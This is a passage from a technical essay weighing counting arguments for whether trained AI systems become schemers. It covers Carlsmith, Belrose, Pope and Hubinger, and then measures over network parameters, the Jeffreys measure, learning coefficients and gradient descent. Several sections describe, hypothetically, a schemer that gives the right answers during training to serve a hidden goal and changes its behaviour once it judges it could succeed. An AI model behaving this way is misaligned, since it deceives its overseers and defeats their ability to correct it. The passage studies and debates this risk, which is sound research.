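This is a strong case against inferring the probability of a behaviour from the number of behaviours like it. But Belrose and Pope also put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and the failure of one form of argument can't by itself justify such a low number. Matthew Barnett made this point in the comments on a copy of the post. He agreed that both of Carlsmith's counting arguments are weak, but thought "no evidence" was too strong and 0.1 percent too confident. Belrose replied that it's fine to call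 a negligible amount of evidence "no evidence".

### Does the failure carry over to scheming?

Belrose and Pope apply the parallel to Carlsmith's hazy argument too. They say one could equally have argued that there are "lots of ways" to overfit, so overfitting deserves substantive weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. In his reply, Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight, but doesn't think that would have been a mistake at the time.

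Carlsmith returns to the example of Bob's dinner, in a town where most of the restaurants are Chinese, and puts a high probability on Chinese food. Then he imagines learning that Bob recently had a choice between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Counting the options would have wrongly favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change his mind much about dinner.

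The analogy works only if Bob's taste in leisure is unrelated to his taste in food. Generalization and goals are more closely connected than that, because the same training algorithm determines both. Carlsmith recognizes this. He says the absence of overfitting could be evidence against scheming if it revealed some property that training favours and schemers lack, but he asks what that property would be. "Behaves the same way on new data as on training data" can't be it, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both cases. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but then we need to know whether schemers are simpler.

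The parallel between overfitting and scheming leaves out that a competent schemer, unlike an overfitted network, does well on new problems for as long as it thinks that good performance serves its goal. High test accuracy therefore rules out overfitting but not scheming. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that every goal is compatible with the training data for an AI that can scheme, because the best way to achieve any goal is to give the right answers during training.

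Another commenter thinks that the general claim "you don't get what you train for, because many things fit the training data" still proves too much. His example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, but placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A huge number of bizarre rules would have fit those levels as well as collecting the coin did, and the network learned none of them.

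The example is good evidence that training doesn't choose among compatible rules at random. Its relevance to schemers is limited, because a network that plays simple video games can't scheme. Also, once the coin moved around, going right earned less reward than collecting the coin, so training could select between the two rules. By hypothesis, two successful schemers earn the same reward even if their goals differ.

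### Counting settings instead

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has given his own counting argument for scheming, commented on Belrose and Pope's post that it contained "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake". He holds that counting functions is never sound, and that one should count parameter settings or programs instead. There may be only one function that adds correctly, but there are many ways to implement it, and each should count.

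The dispute was partly about whether counting functions makes sense at all. Belrose pointed out that she was listing functions over a finite set of whole numbers, and asked whether Hubinger really thought this was not a well-defined mathematical object. She is right on this point, because there are finitely many addition tables, and a finite set has a uniform distribution.

The objection is stronger for goals. If a goal is a function that gives each state of the world a score, and a score can be any real number, then there is no uniform distribution over goals, for the same reason that there is none over an unbounded line. If there are finitely many states, limiting the scores to a bounded range makes a uniform distribution possible. But, as with the cubes, a distribution that is uniform over the scores isn't uniform over their squares.

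Hubinger is right that the overfitting argument doesn't apply to a count over settings. In the network with 27 settings, equal weight on settings already differs sharply from equal weight on behaviours, and the share of settings that generalize well could be large even if the share of behaviours is tiny. But counting settings also removes the original reason for believing that schemers outnumber non-schemers. There might be more schemer-like goals, because a schemer can want almost anything, but it is much harder to tell how many parameter settings implement each goal. If one kind of non-schemer had a million times as many implementations as each kind of schemer, it would take a million kinds of schemer to match it.

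This is Belrose's main answer. She thinks counting parameter settings or programs gives much weaker support for scheming than counting functions does, so she believes she attacked the strongest version of the argument. She would read "there are lots of ways to do X" as "networks that do X have high measure", an empirical claim that people can debate once they agree on a measure. Hubinger concedes that nobody understands parameter space well enough to run the argument there. So a valid method of counting exists, but nobody has yet used it to count schemers.

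The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post about how the answer depends on what one counts. One commenter proposes taking a network built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but with a quadrillion layers, and counting every way of filling in its weights in a fixed number format. Some fraction of these settings will produce a superintelligent network, and some fraction of those networks will be friendly. The commenter expects the second fraction to be vanishingly small, and thinks that making it large would require building a lot of very specific information into the weighting.

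The set is finite, so both fractions exist, assuming somebody can say which settings are superintelligent and which are friendly. The post's author replies with an analogy to evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would probably produce blobs of brain, and very few would produce anything with legs. Yet evolution often produces clever animals with legs, because legs are useful. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process in which not killing people is as natural an outcome as legs. Neither writer calculates anything, but the reply identifies the gap in the argument, since a fraction of all superintelligent settings leaves out how anybody would arrive at one of them.

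### Weighting programs by length

Hubinger's other proposal is to count programs. He told Belrose that he usually thinks of his argument as a count over infinite bit strings. The idea comes from Solomonoff's method of weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs. The weights look less arbitrary given that a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all infinite bit strings begin with any particular n-bit program, so shorter programs get more weight.

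A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program written in its own code. Suppose its code marks where each program ends, and its input bits come from tossing a fair coin. The probability that the tosses produce a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). A given 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and an 11-bit program half as often, so equal weight on every *bit* gives exponentially more weight to short programs. The weights add up to at most 1, because no program is the beginning of another. Some programs run forever, so one has to rescale the weights of the rest to add up to 1. A behaviour's induced probability is then the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it, just as it was for settings.

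Under these weights the overfitting argument gives the opposite answer. The programs that add have far more weight than those that overfit, even though the tables that overfit vastly outnumber the one that adds. Suppose for illustration that the shortest program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that stores the 992 training answers as arbitrary numbers needs about 14.3 bits for each answer, or about 14,173 bits in total. All programs that begin with the same 14,173 bits share a weight of 2^(−14,173), however many there are and however they treat the other problems. The addition program has a weight of 2^(−1,000), which is about 10^3,965 times as large.

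This also answers a second parallel argument by Belrose and Pope. Carlsmith discusses the idea that schemers might be favoured because their goals can be very simple. Belrose and Pope respond that an overfitted network could also be simple outside the training data, for example by always giving the same answer there, so the same reasoning would predict overfitting. Carlsmith doubts that it's simple to fit the training data and then switch to something completely different. The arithmetic supports him, because although the constant answer adds little to the program's length, the program still has to store the 14,173 bits.

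The weakness of program counting is that the weights depend on the choice of machine. If machine B can imitate machine A using a translator of *c* bits, then any program for A also runs on B with the translator in front of it. The weight of a behaviour on B is therefore at least 2^(−*c*) times its weight on A. The same holds in the other direction, though the translator may have a different length. Changing the machine thus multiplies each weight by a factor within fixed limits. But with a translator of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, a weight could fall by a factor of about 10^301. The factor can also differ between behaviours, so a change of machine can reverse which of two behaviours has more weight.

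Carlsmith notes that people often ignore this factor because it's only a constant, and says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter. For many purposes they don't, because enough data will outweigh any constant. If one hypothesis gives each new observation twice the probability that another does, it gains a factor of 2^1,000 over the other after 1,000 observations. But this requires the hypotheses to assign different probabilities to the data. A schemer and a non-schemer that both earn full reward may behave identically in training, in which case no amount of training data changes the initial ratio of their weights. That ratio depends on the machine, so the constant could matter in this case.

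Even with the machine fixed, it's unclear whether schemers get more weight. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". He illustrates this with "The goal is", which is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". If the AI takes as its goal whatever random bits come after the short version, it could end up with almost any goal. Added up over all the possible random bits, the weight of those goals equals the weight of the short specification. The illustration assumes that the AI stores its goal in a separate place, which people also dispute.

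Carlsmith tries to estimate how much simplicity a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Then each concept takes on average at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer has to understand honesty too, since it needs to know what its trainers want, so it can save parameters only in how it points to one concept instead of another as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model, which Carlsmith thinks is very small.

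How much a 50-bit saving in description length matters depends on how strongly real training favours short descriptions. Under program-length weights, each bit saved doubles the weight, so saving 50 bits multiplies it by 2^50, or about a quadrillion. If training instead favours simplicity because it leaves more parameters free for other work, saving 50 bits in a model with a trillion parameters makes almost no difference.

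Carlsmith also considers the strong version, in which training selects very hard for simple goals and ignores everything else. A model trained to collect gold coins might then end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, because that is the simplest long-term goal available. He is sceptical of predictions like this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path that training takes.

Program length also ignores running time. A 1,000-bit program gets the same weight whether it finishes in a second or a century, whereas a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. A schemer has to track both the truth and its false story, so a weighting that penalizes slow programs would count somewhat against it. Belrose goes further and says that the case of infinite bit strings has "zero relevance to deep learning", because Solomonoff's method is physically impossible to carry out and works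 very differently from gradient descent. That seems too strong, since counting programs does explain how a method can consider an enormous range of functions and still generalize, even though it can't provide numbers for a neural network.

### Do networks favour simple behaviours?

The remaining possibility is that the network's own parameters behave somewhat like programs, so that simple behaviours get most of the induced probability. To test this, we need a definition of "simple" that doesn't already mean "probable". If a behaviour counts as simple because training tends to produce it, then "training favours simple behaviours" is true by definition. Carlsmith calls this circular version "trivial simplicity", and Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint.

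With an independent definition, such as the length of the shortest program, a short argument gives part of the answer. Suppose an architecture and a distribution over its settings give a behaviour the probability 1/1,024. A standard coding method can then give that behaviour a label of about 10 bits, because at most 1,024 behaviours can be that probable. The label and a description of the architecture and distribution together identify the behaviour, so it has a program of about 10 bits plus *c*, where *c* is the length of the description. In general, a behaviour whose shortest program has *K* bits has an induced probability of at most about 2^(*c* − *K*).

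This is only an upper bound, so a complicated behaviour can't have a high probability unless the architecture has a long description, but a simple behaviour can have a low one. In the network with 27 settings, "*x*1" is about as simple as a behaviour can be, yet only one setting produces it, the same number as for "*x*1 and not *x*2". Equal weight on all 10^430,100,828 addition tables also satisfies the bound, and it doesn't favour simple behaviours at all. The bound therefore allows a preference for simplicity, but we need measurements to find out whether a real architecture has one.

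Carlsmith cites 2021 work by Mingard reporting evidence that the initialization distribution puts more probability on simpler functions. Mingard connects this with a theoretical result, the Levin bound. Carlsmith says he hasn't looked into it in any depth, and concludes only that if it's correct, a preference for simplicity exists before training begins.

The mechanism is clearest for very wide networks. Belrose points to the *neural network Gaussian process*, which describes the functions produced by drawing such a network's parameters at random. On any list of inputs, the outputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, and the outputs for two similar inputs are usually strongly correlated. Suppose the network answers yes when its output is positive. It then gives two inputs the same answer about 86 percent of the time if their outputs have a correlation of 0.9, and about 95 percent of the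 time if the correlation is 0.99. If the correlation were 0 for every pair of inputs, the answers would be independent coin tosses, and every labelling of the inputs would be equally likely.

Random wide networks therefore favour functions whose outputs change slowly as the input changes, which researchers call low-frequency functions. Belrose says that this holds under weak assumptions about the nonlinear function and the spread of the starting parameters. Smoothness is only one kind of simplicity. For example, a function that outputs yes for even numbers and no for odd ones has a very short program but a very high frequency.

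Extra layers can increase the share of settings that compute trivial behaviours. Suppose that the 27-setting network passes its output *h* to a second unit, which outputs 1 if *v* × *h* + *c* is above 0, with *v* and *c* again limited to −1, 0 and 1. This gives 243 settings. For seven of the nine choices of *v* and *c*, the final output is the same whatever *h* is, so all 27 settings of the first unit give the same behaviour. "Always 0" now has 151 settings and "always 1" has 70, which together make up 91 percent of the total, compared with 59 percent in the smaller network. When a behaviour doesn't depend on part of a network, the parameters in that part can take any value, so more settings produce that behaviour.

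The extra layer also changes the relative probabilities of the four behaviours that remain after the two training examples used earlier. In the smaller network they had one setting each. Now *x*1, *x*2 and OR have two settings each and AND has one, so OR is twice as probable as AND. Simplicity doesn't explain this difference, because a program for AND is no longer than a program for OR. The difference comes from the number format, which lets the first unit compute "neither" but not "not both". The second unit can therefore produce OR by reversing "neither", but it has no such second route to AND.

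Belrose and Pope think that a preference for low frequencies counts against scheming. A schemer has to behave well while being watched and then change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This should be hard to learn for a network that favours slowly changing functions. The consideration is reasonable, but its weight is uncertain because capable language models already make sharp distinctions. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and models learn to respond to that change. Two situations that look almost identical as text can also have very different internal representations in the model, so a function that changes slowly across those representations may change abruptly across the text.

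## How the measure depends on the way parameters are written

In the deeper version of the 27-setting network, OR was twice as probable as AND only because of the number format. Every count of settings and every volume depends in this way on the *parametrization*, the coordinates or number format in which engineers write a network's parameters. A new parametrization can leave every network's behaviour unchanged and still change which behaviour most settings produce.

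### Uniform in one coordinate, uneven in another

For real-valued parameters this is the cube factory again, and calculus has an exact rule for it. A probability *density* is probability per unit of length. Suppose a parameter *w* has the density *p*(*w*), and somebody rewrites it with a new coordinate *u*, so that each *u* corresponds smoothly to one *w*. The *change-of-variables formula* gives the density of *u*:

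*q*(*u*) = *p*(*w*) × |d*w*/d*u*|

The last factor is how much *w* changes per unit change in *u* at that point. With many parameters, a determinant called the Jacobian replaces it and gives the factor by which small volumes grow or shrink.

A weight *w* between 0 and 1 can be written as *w* = *u*², with *u* also between 0 and 1. If *u* is uniform, the probability that *w* is below 0.25 is 1/2, since that requires *u* < 0.5. If *w* is uniform, the probability is 1/4. By the change-of-variables formula, a distribution that is flat in *u* has density 1/(2√*w*) in *w*, which is 5 at *w* = 0.01 and 0.5 at *w* = 1. The formula converts each distribution correctly, but a distribution that is flat in one coordinate isn't flat in the other, so "equal weight for equal volumes" means something different in each coordinate system.

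Changing how the parameters are written can change the relative volumes of two regions by any factor. Suppose the parameter settings compatible with training form two separate regions, one of well-behaved networks and one of badly behaved networks. A new coordinate can stretch one axis a millionfold across the well-behaved region and leave the other region alone. Every setting still computes what it did before, but the well-behaved region is now a million times larger relative to the other.

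Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that such inconsistencies come from leaving the unit of volume implicit. If we write the unit down and convert it whenever we change coordinates, all coordinate systems agree. Their example is a trained network's *marginal likelihood*, roughly the probability of the training data averaged over a distribution of settings. In ordinary coordinates its estimated logarithm was −212.7. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a group of weights separately, the usual calculation gave −227.1. The network fitted the data equally well both times, yet the two estimates of the marginal likelihood differ by a factor of about 1.8 million. Converting the unit of volume removes the gap. But this works for any unit, so it doesn't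 determine which one to start with, and we have to choose one before we can make a claim about most networks.

### Bit patterns and the two zeros

Counting the finitely many parameter settings a real computer can store doesn't avoid the choice. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for a power of two and 23 for the digits. As Exploring Binary's *The Spacing of Binary Floating-Point Numbers* explains, every interval between neighbouring powers of two therefore contains the same number of gaps between representable numbers. There are 2^23, or 8,388,608, gaps between 1 and 2, and as many between 2^100 and 2^101.

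Small numbers take up a large share of the bit patterns in 32-bit floating point. According to *floating points between zero and one*, 1,065,353,216 patterns represent numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. Their negatives bring the total to 2,130,706,432 of the 4,278,190,080 finite patterns, so about 49.8 percent of the patterns lie strictly between −1 and 1. The format reaches about 3.4 × 10^38 in both directions. If all values in that range were equally likely, the probability of a number between −1 and 1 would be about 3 × 10^−39. Weighting bit patterns equally is closer to a uniform distribution over the logarithm of a number's size than over the number itself.

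The choice of format matters even when the number of bits stays the same. Half precision and bfloat16 are both common 16-bit formats, but the largest number in half precision is 65,504, while bfloat16 reaches about 3.4 × 10^38 with coarser steps. About 44 percent of bfloat16's finite patterns stand for numbers too large for half precision. Switching formats to avoid overflow therefore also changes what "most settings" means.

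Some formats also have two bit patterns for the same number. Standard floating point, for example, has a positive and a negative zero, which are equal in value. This also happens if we store the 27-setting network, whose parameters are each −1, 0 or 1, in two bits per parameter. Two bits have four patterns for these three values, so one value gets two patterns. If one bit stores the sign and the other the size, that value is zero.

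A setting with one zero then has two bit patterns, and a setting with two zeros has four. After the two training examples used earlier, four behaviours remained, with one setting each:

| Behaviour | *w*1, *w*2, *b* | Equal weight on settings | Two codes for 0 | Two codes for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 4/11 | 1/6 |
| *x*2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 4/11 | 1/6 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 2/11 | 1/3 |
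| AND | 1, 1, −1 | 1/4 | 1/11 | 1/3 |

If two codes stand for 0, AND is a quarter as probable as *x*1. If the spare code stands for 1 instead, AND is twice as probable as *x*1. The networks, the training data and the number of bits are the same in both cases.

Ignoring duplicate codes restores the four equal probabilities. It does not correct for the uneven spacing of floating-point numbers, because nearly every bit pattern stands for a different value.

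### Rescaling and flatness

In a ReLU network, the weights on both sides of a hidden layer can be rescaled without changing the network's behaviour. This creates duplicate settings that no change of number format can remove. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish such a *symmetry*, which connects different settings within one coordinate system, from a reparametrization, which gives every setting new coordinates.

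The rescaling symmetry undermined a popular way of comparing trained networks. Many researchers thought that networks generalize better if they lie in a flat part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Researchers often measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes around the minimum. A flat minimum has many good parameter settings close by, so flatness seems to reflect how many good settings there are in that region.

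The earlier ReLU network with weights *u* and *v* has to turn 2 into 6. For positive *u* its loss is (2*uv* − 6)², and at any perfect fit the curvatures in the *u* and *v* directions add up to 8(*u*² + *v*²). This sum is 80 at (1, 3) and about 7,200 at (30, 0.1), although both settings give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero curvature has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. They also showed that reparametrization can make one minimum much flatter or sharper than others that originally had about the same curvature. Flatness in the raw coordinates therefore can't show how common a behaviour is.

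*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) tries to fix this problem with flatness by replacing ordinary curvature with a version that stays the same when the parameters change but the function doesn't. It also claims that such changes, for example rescaling, can make ordinary sharpness arbitrarily large or small. This is only half true of the network above, where rescaling can make the sum 8(*u*² + *v*²) arbitrarily large but can't bring it below 48, its value when *u* = *v*.

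Volume is sometimes less sensitive to rescaling than curvature is. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines a two-parameter model at the point (*b*, 1/*b*) and finds that the estimated volume of the surrounding basin doesn't depend on *b*. But this model has only one weight into the layer and one out of it. By Dinh and colleagues' formula, rescaling by a factor of α multiplies the volume of a small region by α^(*n*1 − *n*2), where *n*1 and *n*2 are the numbers of weights into and out of the layer. With 100 weights in and ten out, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones makes a small region about 10^27 times as large.

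### The Jeffreys measure

One way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to measure how much a network's behaviour changes instead of how far its parameters move. The *Fisher information* describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small change in a parameter. For a single parameter, it is the average squared slope of the output's log-probability. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed using its square root as a density.

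This density defines the same measure in every coordinate system. If one unit of *u* covers three units of *w*, then slopes with respect to *u* are three times as steep, the Fisher information is nine times as large, and its square root is three times as large, which matches the factor in the change-of-variables formula. With many parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the density is proportional to the square root of its determinant.

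Suppose a network answers yes with the same probability *q* to every question. Its Fisher information is 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the Jeffreys measure assigns probability 1/3 to values of *q* below 1/4. This probability stays the same if we describe the network by its log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A uniform distribution over *q* assigns those values probability 1/4, and no uniform distribution over the log-odds exists because they have no upper or lower limit.

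*Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* derives the Jeffreys measure by dividing parameter space into small regions whose members nobody could tell apart using data, and giving each region equal weight. The measure is therefore roughly uniform over distinguishable behaviours, which makes it the best candidate so far for a measure that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

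For neural networks, however, the determinant is often zero. In the earlier network, which depends only on *u* + *v*, the Fisher information is zero everywhere in the direction that leaves the sum unchanged. The density is then zero at every setting, and no rescaling can make the total 1. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that networks with more parameters than they need generally have this problem. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019) concludes that the Jeffreys measure is not well defined for deep networks. It adds a small constant to the Fisher information in every direction, together with a Gaussian-like weighting. This gives a usable measure, but a constant that is the same in every direction in one set of coordinates may not be in another.

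Even where the determinant is usually positive, the Jeffreys measure can give little weight to simple networks. For example, a network might compute *a* × tanh(*bx*), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. When *a* = 0, the network outputs 0 whatever *b* is, so the Fisher determinant is zero. Near *a* = 0, the Jeffreys density is proportional to |*a*|. If *a* can range from −1 to 1 and the outputs have random noise of a fixed size, settings with |*a*| below 0.1 get 1 percent of the probability, compared with 10 percent under a uniform distribution over *a*. The Jeffreys measure therefore removes much of the extra weight that simple behaviours get because many settings produce them.

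The Jeffreys measure also depends on the inputs. *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) computes a network's Fisher information as an average over a sample of inputs, and a different sample can give a different measure. Suppose a network with one weight *w* answers yes to an input *x* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)). The Jeffreys probability that *w* exceeds 2 is about 22 percent if every input is 1 and about 9 percent if every input is 2.

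This is a problem for an argument about scheming, because a change that alters a network's behaviour only outside the training data has zero Fisher information on the training inputs. Distinguishing a schemer from a non-schemer that behaves identically in training requires a sample that includes inputs on which they differ, and somebody has to decide which inputs to include and how common they will be.

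Parameters that hardly matter also affect the measure. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) shows that the weight along the important directions depends on the volume of all the unimportant ones. If two groups of networks differ in one important respect, and each of 20 unimportant directions is twice as long for one group, in units of Fisher information, that group gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. If these directions are all very short, no realistic experiment could detect the differences along them, which is why *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) calls the effect an under-appreciated source of bias. The 2017 paper argues for a distribution that maximizes the information expected from a finite amount of data, but that distribution depends on how much data we assume.

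### Treating equivalent settings as one

Another remedy is to merge parameter settings that compute the same thing before measuring anything. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) groups settings that give identical predictions on a chosen set of data points and treats each group as one point of a *quotient space*. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) merges settings that differ only by rescaling or by the order of the hidden units, defines flatness on the resulting space, and proves links between this kind of flatness and generalization.

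Merging solves the problems caused by pure duplication. The two codes for zero become one, and (1, 3) and (30, 0.1) become the same network. It also removes the copies produced by reordering hidden units. A layer with ten different units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same behaviour.

But merging parameter settings that compute the same function does not determine how large the regions of the resulting space of classes are. In the ReLU network with weights *u* and *v*, each class with positive *u* corresponds to a value of the product *r* = *uv*. As with the cubes, a uniform distribution over *r* is not uniform over *r*², so the measure still depends on an arbitrary choice of how to label the classes.

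Complete merging also has a drawback. If we merge all settings with the same behaviour and give the classes equal weight, we are counting behaviours again, and nearly all of the addition tables that fit the training data are wrong on new problems. Merging this way discards the number of settings behind each behaviour, which could have favoured the simple ones. We could instead merge settings that agree on a chosen set of data points, but if those points are the training data, a single class can contain both schemers and non-schemers.

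### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory takes the opposite approach. It studies models in which many parameter settings can give the same behaviour, and it keeps the effect of that duplication. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to individual trained networks.

Start at a minimum of the loss and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) usually behaves like

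*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. (Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor.) A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. If the loss is *w*², the settings within ε have a length of 2 × ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2 × ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 10^−8 the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, a ratio of 100, and the ratio keeps growing as ε falls.

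A change of coordinates can change the volume, but it doesn't change the exponent. Writing *w* as *t*/3 makes the length in the first example three times as large, which changes only *c*. Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse, because near the minimum such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two fixed positive numbers. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the corresponding result for interior points and analytic changes of coordinates.

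If two minima have different exponents, the one with the smaller exponent has more room around it in any coordinates once ε is small enough. How small ε must be still depends on the coordinates. Suppose one region has a volume of 10^6 × ε^(1/2) and another has a volume of ε^(1/4). The second is larger only when ε is below 10^−24. A real network has a finite loss tolerance, so constants such as the 10^6 here may decide which region is larger.

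The coefficient matters most in Bayesian learning, which starts with a distribution over settings and gives more weight to those that fit the data. If two solutions fit *n* examples equally well and have coefficients λ1 and λ2, the weight of the first relative to the second scales roughly as *n*^(λ2 − λ1). With a million examples and a difference of 10, that is a factor of 10^60, ignoring constants. The advantage of a lower coefficient depends on the starting distribution having positive density at the special settings. Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the Jeffreys density is zero there, which raises the coefficient to at least half the number of parameters.

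A low coefficient doesn't mean that a behaviour is simple in itself. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter *w* between 0 and 1 that outputs

*w*⁸ × *f*1(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸) × *f*2(*x*)

where *f*1 is very simple and *f*2 is a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table has 1/16, so Bayesian learning in this model favours the table. If we use *s* = *w*⁸ as the parameter instead, both coefficients are 1/2. The invariance proof doesn't apply to this change, because its inverse isn't smooth at 0. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and think that parameters in real networks may work more like the source code of a program. They leave that as a conjecture.

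The coefficient also depends on the distribution of the data and is hard to calculate exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by varying the parameters near their trained values and averaging the rise in loss. Their estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known from theory. The true values are not known for ResNet18, an image classifier, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all went with lower estimates and better test accuracy. Theorists are still working on much smaller networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) aims for upper bounds rather than exact values.

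The coefficient's role in Bayesian learning has been proved, but Lau and colleagues only suspect that it plays a similar role in SGD. Nobody has shown that schemers and non-schemers have different coefficients, and if the coefficients are equal, the theory doesn't favour either.

### The distribution that engineers actually use

The initialization distribution, which kept the Gaussian volumes finite, is the most straightforward of the four remedies. A random-number generator draws the starting parameters, so each region of parameter space has a definite probability. Describing the same networks in other coordinates doesn't change these probabilities, because the change-of-variables formula converts the distribution to match.

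Suppose a weight *w* starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is about 8 percent. Rewriting the weight as *t* = 10*w* doesn't change this probability, because *t* has a standard deviation of 10 and the same range becomes −1 to 1. The measure is also well defined when several parameter settings encode the same network, because the random initialization determines how often each setting comes up.

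Rewriting the parameters leaves the distribution over networks unchanged, but the instruction "use a standard deviation of 1" then describes a different distribution. If an engineer switches to *t* and keeps that instruction, the probability rises to 68 percent. Kristiadi and colleagues make a similar point about the *standard* and *neural tangent kernel* parametrizations, two common ways of writing very wide networks. They argue that these are different models with different distributions over functions, although people often treat them as two descriptions of one model and may write down the same Gaussian for both.

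Scherlis and Belrose chose this kind of measure over the learning coefficient partly to compare actual sizes at ordinary loss levels. Its weakness is that engineers choose an initialization distribution to make training work, so the distribution describes networks before they have learned anything. It could also describe trained networks if training kept only the draws that fit the data. But gradient descent moves the parameters, and how it moves them depends on the coordinates.

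### Gradient descent in different coordinates

Suppose a model has two coefficients, *b*1 and *b*2, and one training example that it fits whenever *b*1 + 2*b*2 = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit the example. The slope of the loss in *b*2 is always twice its slope in *b*1, so a run that starts at (0, 0) moves in a straight line to (0.4, 0.8).

Now suppose we write the coefficients as squares, *b*1 = *u*1² and *b*2 = *u*2², and start both *u*1 and *u*2 at 0.01. Each coefficient then starts at 0.0001, practically the same place as before, but with very small steps the run ends at about (0.010, 0.995). Both runs fit the training example perfectly. On a new input that involves only *b*1, the first model predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.010.

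The squares change the result because the slope of the loss in *u*1 is 2*u*1 times the slope in *b*1. Each *u* therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the relative growth rate of *u*2 is twice that of *u*1. By the end, *u*1 has grown about tenfold and *u*2 about a hundredfold.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed this effect for any number of coefficients. They write each coefficient as the difference of two squares, so that it starts at zero however large the starting parameters are. Gradient descent then finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values when the starting parameters are very small, and the one with the smallest sum of squares when they are very large. Applied to the example above, their formula gives (0.010, 0.995) when all the parameters start at 0.01, (0.097, 0.952) when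 they start at 0.1, and (0.394, 0.803) when they start at 1.

The size of the initial parameters can determine whether a model learns anything useful. Woodworth and colleagues consider data in which only a few of many inputs matter. If the parameters start small, the number of examples the model needs grows with the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs. If they start large, it grows with the total, and with fewer examples the model fits the training data perfectly but fails on new data. The exact theorem covers only simple linear models, though their experiments with deep ReLU networks showed qualitatively similar behaviour.

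In principle, one can correct for the choice of coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent implicitly uses a unit of distance, and that converting this unit along with the parameters makes the path the same in all coordinates. *Natural gradient descent* does this automatically by measuring distance with the Fisher information, although the invariance is only approximate with steps of realistic size. Standard training software doesn't make the correction for ordinary gradient descent.

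Scherlis and Belrose regard Adam and similar optimizers as rough approximations of natural gradient descent. They suggest that these optimizers partly undo the architecture's tendency to give simple functions more of the parameter space, which might be why they often generalize worse than SGD. Kristiadi and colleagues found that Adam tends to reach much sharper minima than SGD, using a measure of sharpness that doesn't depend on the coordinates. This result is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't test it.

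In any particular training run, the parametrization affects the outcome, as the step size does, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that a scale for the cubes was. If engineers write *b* as *u*², the computer takes its steps in *u*, and describing the trained model in terms of *b* afterwards doesn't change where the run stopped. A claim about which networks training favours therefore has to specify the parametrization.

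## What probabilities a training process assigns

A training run ends at one parameter setting, and the seed determines which one. To predict what training will produce, we need the probabilities of the possible end points.

A *training recipe* is everything that defines a run except its seed: the architecture, the data, the initialization distribution, the optimizer and settings such as the step size. Suppose an engineer keeps the recipe fixed, draws the starting parameters and the order of the examples at random, and trains the network. The *outcome distribution* gives each set of networks the probability that the result falls in it. If *s* is the random draw and *T*(*s*) is the network that training produces from it, then

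P(*A*) = the probability of drawing an *s* for which *T*(*s*) is in *A*.

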